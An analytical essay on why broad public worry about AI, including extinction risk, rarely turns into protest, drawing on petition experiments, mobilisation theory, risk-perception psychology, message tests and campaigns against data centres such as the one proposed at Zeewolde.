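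Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in March, found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured, which suggests that AI's usefulness isn't what keeps people quiet. Young adults are often both hopeful and worried about AI. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* describes a US poll in which 45% of people under 30 thought AI was likely to produce economic gains that benefit everyone, a larger share than among older adults, but 60% worried about losing jobs they rely on.

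Most users would also lose little in a pause, since the main proposals would let them keep using existing chatbots and other models. Many people may not realise this, and others may be looking forward to what better models could do for medicine or their own work. Still, support for stronger laws is so broad that it must include many people who use AI and like it. Liking AI products probably keeps some people from marching, but it cannot explain most of the gap between agreement and action.

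### A petition that people said they would sign

Battiston and colleagues measured the difference between what people say they will do and what they do. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults, split almost evenly between the United States, Germany and Italy. Some respondents, chosen at random, first read a short speech by an invented politician. In one version the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, in another the politician warned of job losses, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and a balanced version combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly to continue. A comparison group of 3,304 people read no speech.

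The researchers then asked everyone whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. They also presented three Change.org petitions, which matched the three speeches, and asked respondents which they would sign, if any. At the end of the survey, respondents could follow a link to sign their chosen petition.

In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign, but only 320 people did, about 3% of the sample and roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Battiston and colleagues had wanted to show the petition link straight after the question, but the polling company did not allow it, and the delay may have reduced the number of signatures.

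The speeches changed what people wanted from politicians more than what they were willing to do themselves. The table shows the differences from the comparison group in percentage points.

| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation, because two of the speeches made people less willing to sign and none made them more willing. The drop came mainly from people who had no settled view of how AI would affect jobs. A speech that stressed both sides, or only the benefits, may have left them less sure that signing was worthwhile. The researchers think this helps explain why parties avoid the subject, since a politician who raised it might persuade voters without getting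 them to act.

Their conclusion is too strong for the pessimistic speech, the closest to what a protest group would say, because that speech did not reduce willingness to sign. The result is still discouraging for campaigners. The speech did more than any other to convince people that politicians should act, but it did not make them measurably more willing to act themselves. The figures in the table are for stated willingness, since the researchers could not link actual signatures to the speeches. The change in policy views did not last. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 respondents about two months later, the groups no longer differed. The study is a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed.

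The survey also provides little evidence about how much support a demand for a pause would attract. The pessimistic petition asked for policies to protect workers, the optimistic one for policies to promote AI, and the balanced one for both. None mentioned extinction or a halt to training. Even the 64% who wanted politicians to intervene may include some who wanted subsidies for AI. A demand for a pause could attract less support than a petition on jobs, because it would put off people who want help for workers but also want better models. It could also attract more, because it is more specific and some people who believe the danger is extreme may see no point in a petition for balanced policies. The survey also predates the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's willingness to act.

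### Four steps between sympathy and a march

In a 1987 article on the Dutch peace movement, the sociologists Klandermans and Oegema distinguish four steps to joining a demonstration. A person must sympathise with the cause, be reached by an attempt to mobilise people, want to take part, and overcome obstacles such as work, illness or a lack of transport. Anyone who fails at one step stays at home, so a low turnout does not by itself mean that the public disagrees.

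The movement they studied brought about 550,000 people to The Hague on 29 October 1983 to demonstrate against the deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. It was the largest peace demonstration the country had ever seen. A petition against the missiles collected 3.75 million signatures, equal to about a quarter of the population. Even with that much support and a network of peace groups across the country, only about 4% of the population marched, or about one marcher for every seven signatures.

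Each step needs different work from organisers. Arguments and news coverage can win sympathy without giving people the time and place of a protest. In a study of the worldwide protests of 15 February 2003 against the invasion of Iraq, Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) describe reaching people as informing them of what is happening, where and when. Motivating people means making sure that they see the benefits of going as outweighing the costs. Political parties, associations and many movement organisations staged the 2003 protests and could invite their own members, whereas Pull the Plug has only a few hundred members to invite.

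The table shows how the steps combine in a hypothetical city of one million adults. All its percentages are invented, and were chosen to give a turnout close to London's in February 2026.

| Step | Assumed share who pass | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathise with a pause | 50% | 500,000 |
| Hear about the march | 2% | 10,000 |
| Want to go | 10% | 1,000 |
| Overcome the barriers and turn up | 30% | 300 |

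Because the shares multiply, the largest gains come from the steps where most people drop out. If the campaign raised the share of the city that sympathises from 50% to 75%, turnout would rise only to 450. If it told 8% of sympathisers about the march instead of 2%, turnout would reach 1,200. Turnout would only double even if everyone in the city sympathised, while the share of sympathisers who hear about the march can rise much further.

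But this probably overstates the effect of publicity. The first people to hear about a march tend to be friends of those already going, as was apparently the case in San Francisco in March 2026, and friends are more likely to turn up than strangers. If only 2% of the 30,000 extra people who heard about the march wanted to go, instead of 10%, turnout would be 480, just slightly more than the campaign would gain from persuading a quarter of the city.

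Turnout would also be 300 if 20% of sympathisers heard about the march but only 1% of those wanted to go. The problem would then be motivation, and a better reason to come would help much more than extra leaflets. Organisers cannot tell from turnout alone which situation they are in. They would have to ask people who stayed away whether they had heard about the march and, if so, whether they had wanted to go.

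In the petition experiment, only about one in fifteen of the people who said they would sign did so, even though everyone had heard of the petitions and signing took only a few clicks. Attending a march takes far more time and effort, which suggests that most people who sympathise with pause campaigns would probably not attend one even if they all knew the time and place.

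## The psychology of risks that cannot be seen

Some researchers think that people are badly equipped to worry about a danger like extinction by AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this view, argue that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people because most of us avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to our own lives. They suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. Other explanations come from research on climate change and charitable giving. Almost none of the original experiments involved AI, so an effect may be real and still not explain why so few people march.

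### Diffuse and invisible risks

A diffuse risk is spread over everyone, so nobody can point to a particular victim. An invisible risk is one that the senses cannot detect. A risk can be diffuse or invisible even when the harm is certain or already happening. Asbestos dust in a school is invisible, but the children are breathing it now. Conversely, a hurricane due on Friday is in the future, but it is easy to picture and threatens an identifiable stretch of coast.

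| Risk | Diffuse | Invisible | Future | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | Yes, it threatens everyone alike | Yes | Yes | Very; experts disagree about whether it could happen |
| Job loss from AI | Partly; some people have already lost work | Partly; a dismissal is obvious, but its cause may not be | Partly | The eventual scale is |
| Climate change | Mostly, though floods and fires have individual victims | The gases are; many effects are not | Partly | The severity is, more than the existence |
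| Radiation from a reactor accident | Partly; people nearby face most of it | Yes, without instruments | Partly; cancers can take years to appear | Yes, for any one person |

Extinction by AI is the only risk in the table that fits all four descriptions. Somebody standing outside a data centre cannot tell whether the computers inside are training a dangerous system or storing photographs. Job loss is easier to grasp because it has identifiable victims, such as Hunter Glenn, the copywriter who joined the July march in San Francisco. Radiation is as hard to detect as a dangerous AI system, but people who live beside a damaged reactor know that they are the ones in danger.

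### Examples, distance and personal experience

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. To demonstrate it in 1973, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 participants chose the first position for most of them, presumably because words that begin with K are easier to recall than words like "ask". Nobody can recall a human extinction, so the same heuristic should lead people to underestimate the chance of one.

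Trippenbach and colleagues support this with data on internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The timing fits the availability heuristic, but one rise in searches is weak evidence, and searching takes much less effort than protesting. Films such as *The Terminator* have also given most people a vivid picture of an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues think these films do harm by making the danger look like a superhero story. If so, people already have vivid examples but treat them as fiction.

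Personal experience affects memory too. In 1977 the psychologists Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker asked participants about a series of adjectives. Each question concerned how the word looked or sounded, what it meant, or whether it described the participant. In a surprise test afterwards, participants best remembered the adjectives they had been asked to relate to themselves. Many later experiments have confirmed this self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people will engage more with harms they can relate to their own lives, such as a lost job or a child's attachment to a chatbot, than with a takeover by machines. Their own message tests also suggest this. But the original experiment measured memory for words, and people can remember a warning without acting on it.

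Psychological distance is a broader idea, covering events that seem far away in time or space, that happen to other people or that seem unlikely. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope (1998) asked students to describe ordinary activities taking place either the next day or the next year. The students described the distant activities more in terms of their purpose and the near ones more in terms of the practical steps. People who think of a catastrophe only in general terms may have little sense of what to do or when to start.

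Some survey results fit this account. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a June 2020 survey of British adults on whether climate change or Covid-19 was the bigger threat to the future. When the question was about the United Kingdom, 42% chose climate change, compared with 55% when it was about the world.

It is less clear how far off people think human extinction is. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites two earlier studies in which a slight majority did not expect humanity to die out at all, and most of the others expected it to take at least 500 years. But in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5% among Americans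 and 15% in a Chinese sample. Asking for a percentage chance within a set period may lead people to take seriously a possibility they would otherwise place in the distant future.

### One victim or eight billion

Charities often appeal for one named child because donors seem to respond more to a person than to a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested this identifiable victim effect by paying people five dollars for a survey and then inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. However, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about a thousand people and found no sign of the effect. If the effect is real, it might explain why extinction by AI, which has no identifiable victim, moves so few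 people.

People can also be insensitive to the size of a harm. In an American survey from the early 1990s, different groups said how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people respond to human deaths in a similar way, a warning that AI could kill eight billion may not move them much more than a warning about a far smaller disaster.

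Schubert and colleagues asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of the question, thought the second difference was much greater because extinction also destroys humanity's whole future. Most participants disagreed. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit, among those who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst.

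| Version of the question | British sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People can no longer have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors would have had an extraordinarily good future | 77% | 67% |

Every change significantly raised the share, except infertility in the US sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. Scenarios with fewer human deaths, or a reminder about the future, shifted some of their attention to the long term.

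This matters less to organisers than to philosophers, because people can be alarmed enough to march without sharing Parfit's view. Someone who thinks that killing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as killing everyone has ample reason to oppose both. In another of Schubert and colleagues' surveys, 78% of Americans called extinction bad, and participants felt strongly that humanity should prevent it, averaging 6.0 on a seven-point scale.

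Coleman and colleagues examined whether people would give preventing extinction a higher priority if they better understood the stakes. When asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's very highest priority, Americans gave a median of 30%, six times their median estimate of the actual risk. Participants did not reason by expected value, a standard way of comparing risks that multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. By that measure, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, so a small chance of extinction could outweigh a certain but much smaller disaster.

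The researchers then tried to change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of one million people. The comparison cut the probability they required for extinction from a median of 20% to 9.5%, evidently by making the larger stakes clearer. But it did not make participants put extinction any further ahead of healthcare, education, law and order, transport or homelessness. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value lowered participants' median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%, but did not change their priorities either.

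Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. That is plausible within each experiment, but answers varied considerably between experiments. On a scale from −3 to +3, untrained participants in the training experiment leaned towards current problems by 0.68, while participants in the city experiment who had not considered the city leaned towards preventing extinction by 0.54. These were online samples, and the questions covered extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and asteroids. The results are good evidence that arithmetic alone does not change priorities, but weaker evidence about where people would rank extinction by AI.

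### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each period. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, described as yearly readings of a pollution index, and asked them to predict the value five years after the last reading. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is over 20,000. In several of their tests, about two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work in which even highly educated people made the same mistake, including some who knew about this tendency to underestimate.

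The argument for AI depends on recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system could speed up work on the next. People who assume steady progress from today's chatbots would expect dangerous systems much later than people who assume accelerating progress. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, this is why scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of very rapid progress, can attract press attention and still seem unrealistic to the public.

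This is one of the best-established biases on the list, but its connection with protest is a guess. People who underestimate exponential growth are wrong about AI only if its progress keeps compounding, and experts disagree about how long it will. The bias also doesn't seem to have left people relaxed about the pace. They can misjudge where AI will be in five years and still want it to slow down today, and nearly two-thirds of British adults already think it is moving too fast.

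### Do people flinch from talk of death?

The claim that people avoid thoughts of death comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and other psychologists proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death would cause overwhelming anxiety if people did not protect themselves from it. When reminded that they will die, people first push the thought away. A few minutes later, once they have stopped suppressing it, they defend their culture and beliefs more strongly, because belonging to something lasting makes death easier to bear. Psychologists call the reminder "mortality salience" and the later reaction "worldview defence".

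In a typical experiment, published in 1994, Greenberg and his colleagues had some American participants write about their own death. Everyone later read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the patriotic essay's writer. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on this research to argue that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then provoke them into dismissing it.

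*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), a much larger study, did not reproduce the 1994 result with more than 2,200 participants at 21 American laboratories. About half the laboratories followed a procedure developed with advice from several of the original researchers and the rest worked out their own from the published article, but neither group found the effect.

Klein and colleagues do not claim that the effect is unreal. They collected the data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when American attitudes to patriotism may have been unusual, and one of the original researchers had said he or she would not run the study at that time. There was also a dispute about which participants to include. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* re-ran the analysis with different data selections and starting assumptions,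 and most versions counted against the effect.

Other attempts have also failed. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five studies that used standard methods. One was meant to test whether imagining the end of all humanity affects people in the same way as imagining their own death. But the basic effect of personal death did not appear, and the pooled results of the five studies did not differ significantly from zero. Hundreds of earlier experiments had apparently supported the theory, but journals are more likely to publish positive results. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on one version of the theory and found a small to medium effect. The effect shrank after correction for publication bias, and in several cases it was no longer statistically significant.

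None of these studies measured whether people avoid a warning about extinction. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, came closer by testing whether people suppress thoughts of death in the first place. More than 3,400 students in 11 countries wrote about either their own death or dental pain. They then completed word fragments, some of which could form death-related words. For example, "COFF_ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee". Some students did this immediately, and others did it after reading an article about a renovated hotel.

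Among the students who had written about death, those who began the word task immediately produced about 0.2 more death-related words, out of a possible six, than those who waited. Rife and colleagues regard this as evidence against the idea that people initially push thoughts of death away. If people did, the students should have produced fewer death-related words straight away and more after the delay. The participants were all students, and the study took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when death may already have been on their minds.

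The research that Trippenbach and colleagues rely on no longer gives much reason to think that most people turn away from talk of extinction, though some surely do, as they do from other unpleasant subjects. Even if the original theory were right, it would not clearly predict hostility to a pause. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a study of advertising in which reminders of death made people resist change, and people who resist change might well want AI companies to slow down.

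### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in 1997 that people have a "finite pool of worry", so as one concern grows, others shrink. She developed the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and both she and Lorraine Whitmarsh later found that the 2008 recession had displaced some concern about climate change. A voter worried about rent, immigration and war might have little worry left for AI.

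The Covid-19 pandemic was an unusually good test because it gave almost everybody something new and serious to worry about. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British adults in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of fairly strict lockdown. Concern about climate change barely changed. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought it was showed no significant change, and the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Participants also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

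Attention to climate change did decline. Evensen and colleagues also analysed almost 124 million British posts on Twitter. The share that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. Twitter users are not typical of the public, but the contrast suggests that people can talk less about a danger without becoming less convinced of it.

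Other research is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of what causes stress in young people, cites studies in which worry about climate change did fall during the pandemic and during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues think climate change may have become a permanent concern for many British people over the previous decade. If long-held worries are harder to displace, worry about AI could be easier to displace because it is much newer. Nobody has yet followed the same people's views of AI through a comparable crisis.

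Polls about AI fit the idea that issues compete for people's attention better than the idea that they compete for people's worry. General concern about AI has remained high through wars and inflation, yet few people name it as the country's most important problem. Coleman and colleagues found a similar pattern for extinction risk in general. When asked about it alone, 63% of Americans in one survey agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. When participants in another survey ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

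### Why dread should help the campaigners

There is also good evidence that people react more strongly to the kind of risk that AI poses. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, on qualities such as how controllable and how new they were. The ratings tended to cluster into two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was high for hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly, involuntary and dangerous to future generations. Unfamiliarity was high for hazards that were new, unobservable, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects.

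Dread mattered most. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they considered it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Nuclear power scored very high on both dimensions. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, American college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, both ranked it riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. Radiation was more frightening because nobody can see, smell or feel it.

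Extinction by AI has nearly all the same qualities. It would be catastrophic, fatal and beyond the control of the people exposed to it, who would not have chosen the risk. Scientists also do not fully understand the systems involved. If Slovic was right, people should dread it and demand strict rules. Fear of nuclear technology brought out vast crowds, so people will evidently protest against a danger they cannot see. The Dutch who marched in 1983 were protesting against missiles, and a nuclear war would also have been diffuse, uncertain and in the future.

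Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that by 1983 everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of Europeans could remember the bombing of their own cities, so nuclear war was not abstract to them. Missiles and reactors also have a location, which gives people nearby a reason to object and a place to do it. This is a reasonable reply, but accepting it means giving up the claim that people cannot engage with the possible death of everyone. The narrower claim that remains is that they need some experience or object to connect it with.

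People may also dread a scenario without dreading the products they use. X-rays expose patients to radiation, yet the students and League members ranked them as much less risky than the experts did, presumably because X-rays are familiar and useful and a doctor is in charge. People who use a chatbot to write emails may see AI as more like an X-ray machine than a nuclear reactor, even if the idea of superintelligence frightens them.

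*Credible Threat*, a more recent study of attitudes to coronavirus and climate change, supports the connection between dread and policy. Ratings of threat and dread again formed a single dimension, and people who felt more threatened by either danger were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it, even after accounting for politics and moral concern. However, people can support such spending in a survey without having to act, and the same is true of the demand for regulation that Slovic measured. His findings fit the broad support for AI laws in polls, but they do not predict how many people will attend a protest to demand such laws.

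### Low priority and low turnout

Competition for attention is the best of these explanations for why AI ranks so low among people's concerns. It explains how people can stay worried about a danger but seldom think about it, and British data from the pandemic show a very similar pattern with climate change. Psychological distance probably contributes, because extinction by AI has no date or amount attached to it, unlike a rent rise. The lack of a familiar example may also contribute, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Exponential growth bias could make the danger seem further off than it is, but nobody appears to have tested whether correcting it changes people's priorities. Fear of death is the weakest explanation, because the main experimental evidence for it has failed to replicate.

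Turnout among people who are already worried is harder to explain. Most of these mechanisms are supposed to stop people from believing in a danger or caring about it, and someone who fears extinction by AI already does both. Many such people may accept the argument without feeling much, and a more vivid or personal danger might move them to act. To find out, researchers would need to compare people who marched with equally worried people who stayed at home, and measure how near and vivid the danger seemed to each group. None of the studies described here did that.

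The most suggestive result comes from a survey in which Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how far different actors could reduce the risk of extinction if they wanted to. Governments scored 5.8, companies 4.9, social movements 4.0 and typical individual citizens 3.0, the lowest. That low rating for individuals need not reflect bias, since one more person at a march of 300 may well make very little difference.

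## Which AI harms move people to act

Some researchers and campaigners have concluded that protest groups are warning the public about the wrong harm. Someone who feels powerless to prevent human extinction may still go to a council meeting to stop a company from building a data centre near their home.

A frame is the harm, cause and remedy that a message presents for an issue. For example, campaigners could write two leaflets about a planned data centre. In one, they could warn that it will push up electricity bills, blame the company that wants to build it and ask the council to refuse permission. In the other, they could warn that the computers inside will train a system nobody can control, blame competition between AI companies and ask for an international treaty. Both leaflets could be accurate, but they would give readers different worries and actions to take.

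### How to test a message

To find out which of two leaflets works better, researchers can randomly assign participants to read one, the other or neither. The three groups should then be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. Researchers need the control group, which reads neither leaflet, to tell whether either leaflet works at all. If 20% of the control group then sign a petition, compared with 26% of those who read about electricity bills, that leaflet probably raised the signing rate by about six percentage points.

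Signing should also require something of participants, even if only a minute of their time and their name. In Battiston and colleagues' petition experiment, far more people said they would sign than signed.

### Social Change Lab's trial

The most relevant experiment is a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. It tested how 3,467 British adults responded to 11 arguments about harms such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The lab preregistered the trial, recording its plans in advance to make it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. According to the lab's own account in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), arguments about environmental harms increased people's willingness to act the most, with job loss much lower and extinction last.

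*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives some of the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The essay does not explain how the lab calculated the index. The scores are very unlikely to be percentages of people, because 100 would mean that every reader was willing to act. Indexes like this often set the top result at 100 and scale the others to it. If the lab did the same, the extinction argument had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one.

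Even if the extinction argument had only a seventh of the environmental argument's effect, the difference between them could be large or small. Extinction would score 14 if the environmental argument made an extra 35% of people willing to act and the extinction argument an extra 5%, but also if the figures were 3.5% and 0.5%. In the second case, neither argument would help a campaign much.

Chance may have affected the order too. If the lab divided its participants equally between the 11 arguments and a control group, each group had about 290 people. With groups of that size, the share of readers who sign a petition could easily differ by several percentage points between two equally persuasive arguments. The gap between first and last place is probably real, but the arguments in between might rank differently if the trial were repeated.

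More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. The entrepreneur takes this as evidence that the trial measured more than good intentions. That is reasonable, and the rate is far higher than the one Battiston and colleagues found for a different petition. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it does not show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction.

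People were more willing to act on harms that were already beginning, or that affected others they felt responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, though it may not have caused it, since politically active people may also be quicker to get angry. Still, anger could explain the ranking, because people usually get angry with somebody, and a company that uses up a town's water is easier to blame than a race between several companies and two superpowers.

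People may not act on the AI harms that worry them most. Transformer reported that earlier research by Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) inferred from this that such weapons were also the most likely to lead to protest. Job loss is a reason to doubt that inference, because people mention it unprompted more than any other AI harm, yet it scored only 58.

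Social Change Lab has close ties to the climate movement. Its founder, James Özden, worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its director used to run policy and advocacy at Oxfam. The lab lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders in a proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. That fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. The lab's finding that environmental arguments work best may still be right, and preregistration offers some protection against bias, but it would be valuable for researchers without these ties to repeat the study.

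### An American test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message's score rose when people picked it as most compelling and fell when they picked it as least compelling.

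Of the six themes, jobs scored highest, followed by children, and extinction scored lowest. Most demographic groups put extinction last or second to last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Wording also affected the scores. One message, about a chatbot that was "a good therapist" until it made the user doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the whole mental health theme's score. Poor wording is less likely to explain extinction's low score, because Trippenbach and colleagues tried three versions and Social Change Lab, using its own wording, also found it weakest.

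The test ranked 18 messages against each other, but it had no control group and nobody had to sign anything, so a message's rank doesn't show whether it persuades people. In the team's focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. This may be why job loss won the message test but did less well when Social Change Lab measured willingness to act.

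| Harm | Social Change Lab (Britain) | Trippenbach and colleagues (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100, the highest score | Not tested |
| Job loss | 58 | Highest score |
| Children | Children's use of AI companions not covered | Second |
| Relationships | 38 | Not a separate theme |
| Extinction | 14, the lowest score | Lowest score |

The two studies had similar findings about extinction, but they don't establish which harm is best to lead with. The message about jobs might not have come first in the United States if an environmental message had also been tested, and a message about children might have done well in Britain too. The entrepreneur notes that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers in the week when Grok, xAI's chatbot, was in the news for producing sexualised images of real people.

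Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral either. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation and a third at Blue State, an agency that runs campaigns for charities and political causes, and they openly call for mobilising the public in their paper. But they also write that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act on AI. They therefore had little reason to want extinction to rank last, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

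### Do extinction stories distract people?

Some critics of the AI safety movement say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms. Across the experiments, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

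Hoes and Gilardi measured concern rather than action, so their findings are compatible with the other two studies. Extinction stories can evidently change what people worry about, even if they seldom get anyone to sign a petition. Groups that campaign on jobs or biased algorithms also have little reason to worry that talk of extinction will reduce public concern about their issues.

### The opposition to data centres

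People have organised against data centres in large numbers, which provides evidence beyond surveys of which harms move people to act. In a 2026 Gallup poll reported by Waging Nonviolence, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, compared with 53% who opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Most Republicans, Democrats and independents were against it. They most often mentioned water, energy, land, noise, air pollution and the lack of local consent.

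Many of these people do not object to AI itself. Only 39% of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, so if both results are accurate, at least 32% would oppose a data centre near their homes without holding that view. A campaign against a local data centre can recruit them much more easily than a campaign against AI could.

The entrepreneur's essay reports that there are more than 800 community groups in 49 states. It also reports that local opposition stalled $156 billion of construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. It gives no source for these totals. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a few very large proposals can dominate the figures. Project Jupiter, a data centre planned for Doña Ana County in New Mexico, would cost $165 billion, more than the entire 2025 total.

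Opponents of data centres have still won clear victories. Seattle adopted a moratorium on them after residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails, and New York's State Assembly passed a bill for a statewide one. In Apex, North Carolina, a coalition of teachers, parents and IT workers defeated a data centre proposal. In Doña Ana County, a candidate for local office campaigned against Project Jupiter with an endorsement from Senator Bernie Sanders. In Britain, Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests on the weekend of the London march, objected that data centres were putting the country's climate targets at risk, according to Jessop (2026), in *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres*.

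The essay contrasts the 300 people at the London march with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition is much easier than attending a march. A fairer comparison would be with the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which collected more than 30,000 signatures but did not stop AI development. The Pennsylvania petition succeeded with far fewer because its signatories lived in one place and local officials had the power to refuse the data centre.

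### Zeewolde, from proposal to withdrawal

In one of the best-documented disputes, Meta proposed a data centre in February 2021 on 410 acres of farmland outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. It would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Local officials had already been negotiating with Meta for two years without publicly naming the company. Residents resented the secrecy, and many objected to giving scarce renewable energy to a foreign company that offered the town little in return.

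Opponents put posters on the town hall and organised a petition. Their allies in The Hague found that the state owned part of the land, and members of both chambers of parliament pressed ministers to use that ownership as leverage. In December 2021, a few days before the council voted, 20 Extinction Rebellion activists occupied the public hall of the council building with banners reading "We want Greta, not Meta". Police removed them, and the council approved the project.

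Within months of the council's vote, the government imposed a moratorium on the largest new data centres, and a party opposed to the project won the local elections. The Senate blocked the sale of the state's land. By July 2022 Meta had given up on the project, and the Netherlands later restricted the largest data centres to two designated areas.

Zeewolde's residents defeated one of the world's largest AI developers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they did not need an opinion about AI or human extinction to do it. Their most dramatic protest drew only 20 people, fewer than most of the AI marches, but they could vote out the council, and the company needed a particular piece of land.

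### Why a building is easier to oppose

A proposed data centre has a known location, so the people who live nearby know that they are affected and can find one another. Its effects are easy to picture and sometimes show up on people's bills. Officials can refuse permission and usually have to decide by a known date, so opponents know when to turn up. Opponents of training a new AI model have none of these advantages. Training can take place in several buildings at once, without a public hearing, and in most countries no official has the power to forbid it.

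*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in 43 cases where people had challenged the use or development of AI. The outcome depended partly on whether the harm was tangible and whether people could attribute it to somebody. It also depended on coalitions, publicity, how the challengers framed the problem, what the institution would lose by conceding and whether anyone could enforce the rules. The sample includes only cases where identifiable challengers made specific demands of identifiable institutions, so it can't show how often people fail to organise because nobody can identify who is responsible.

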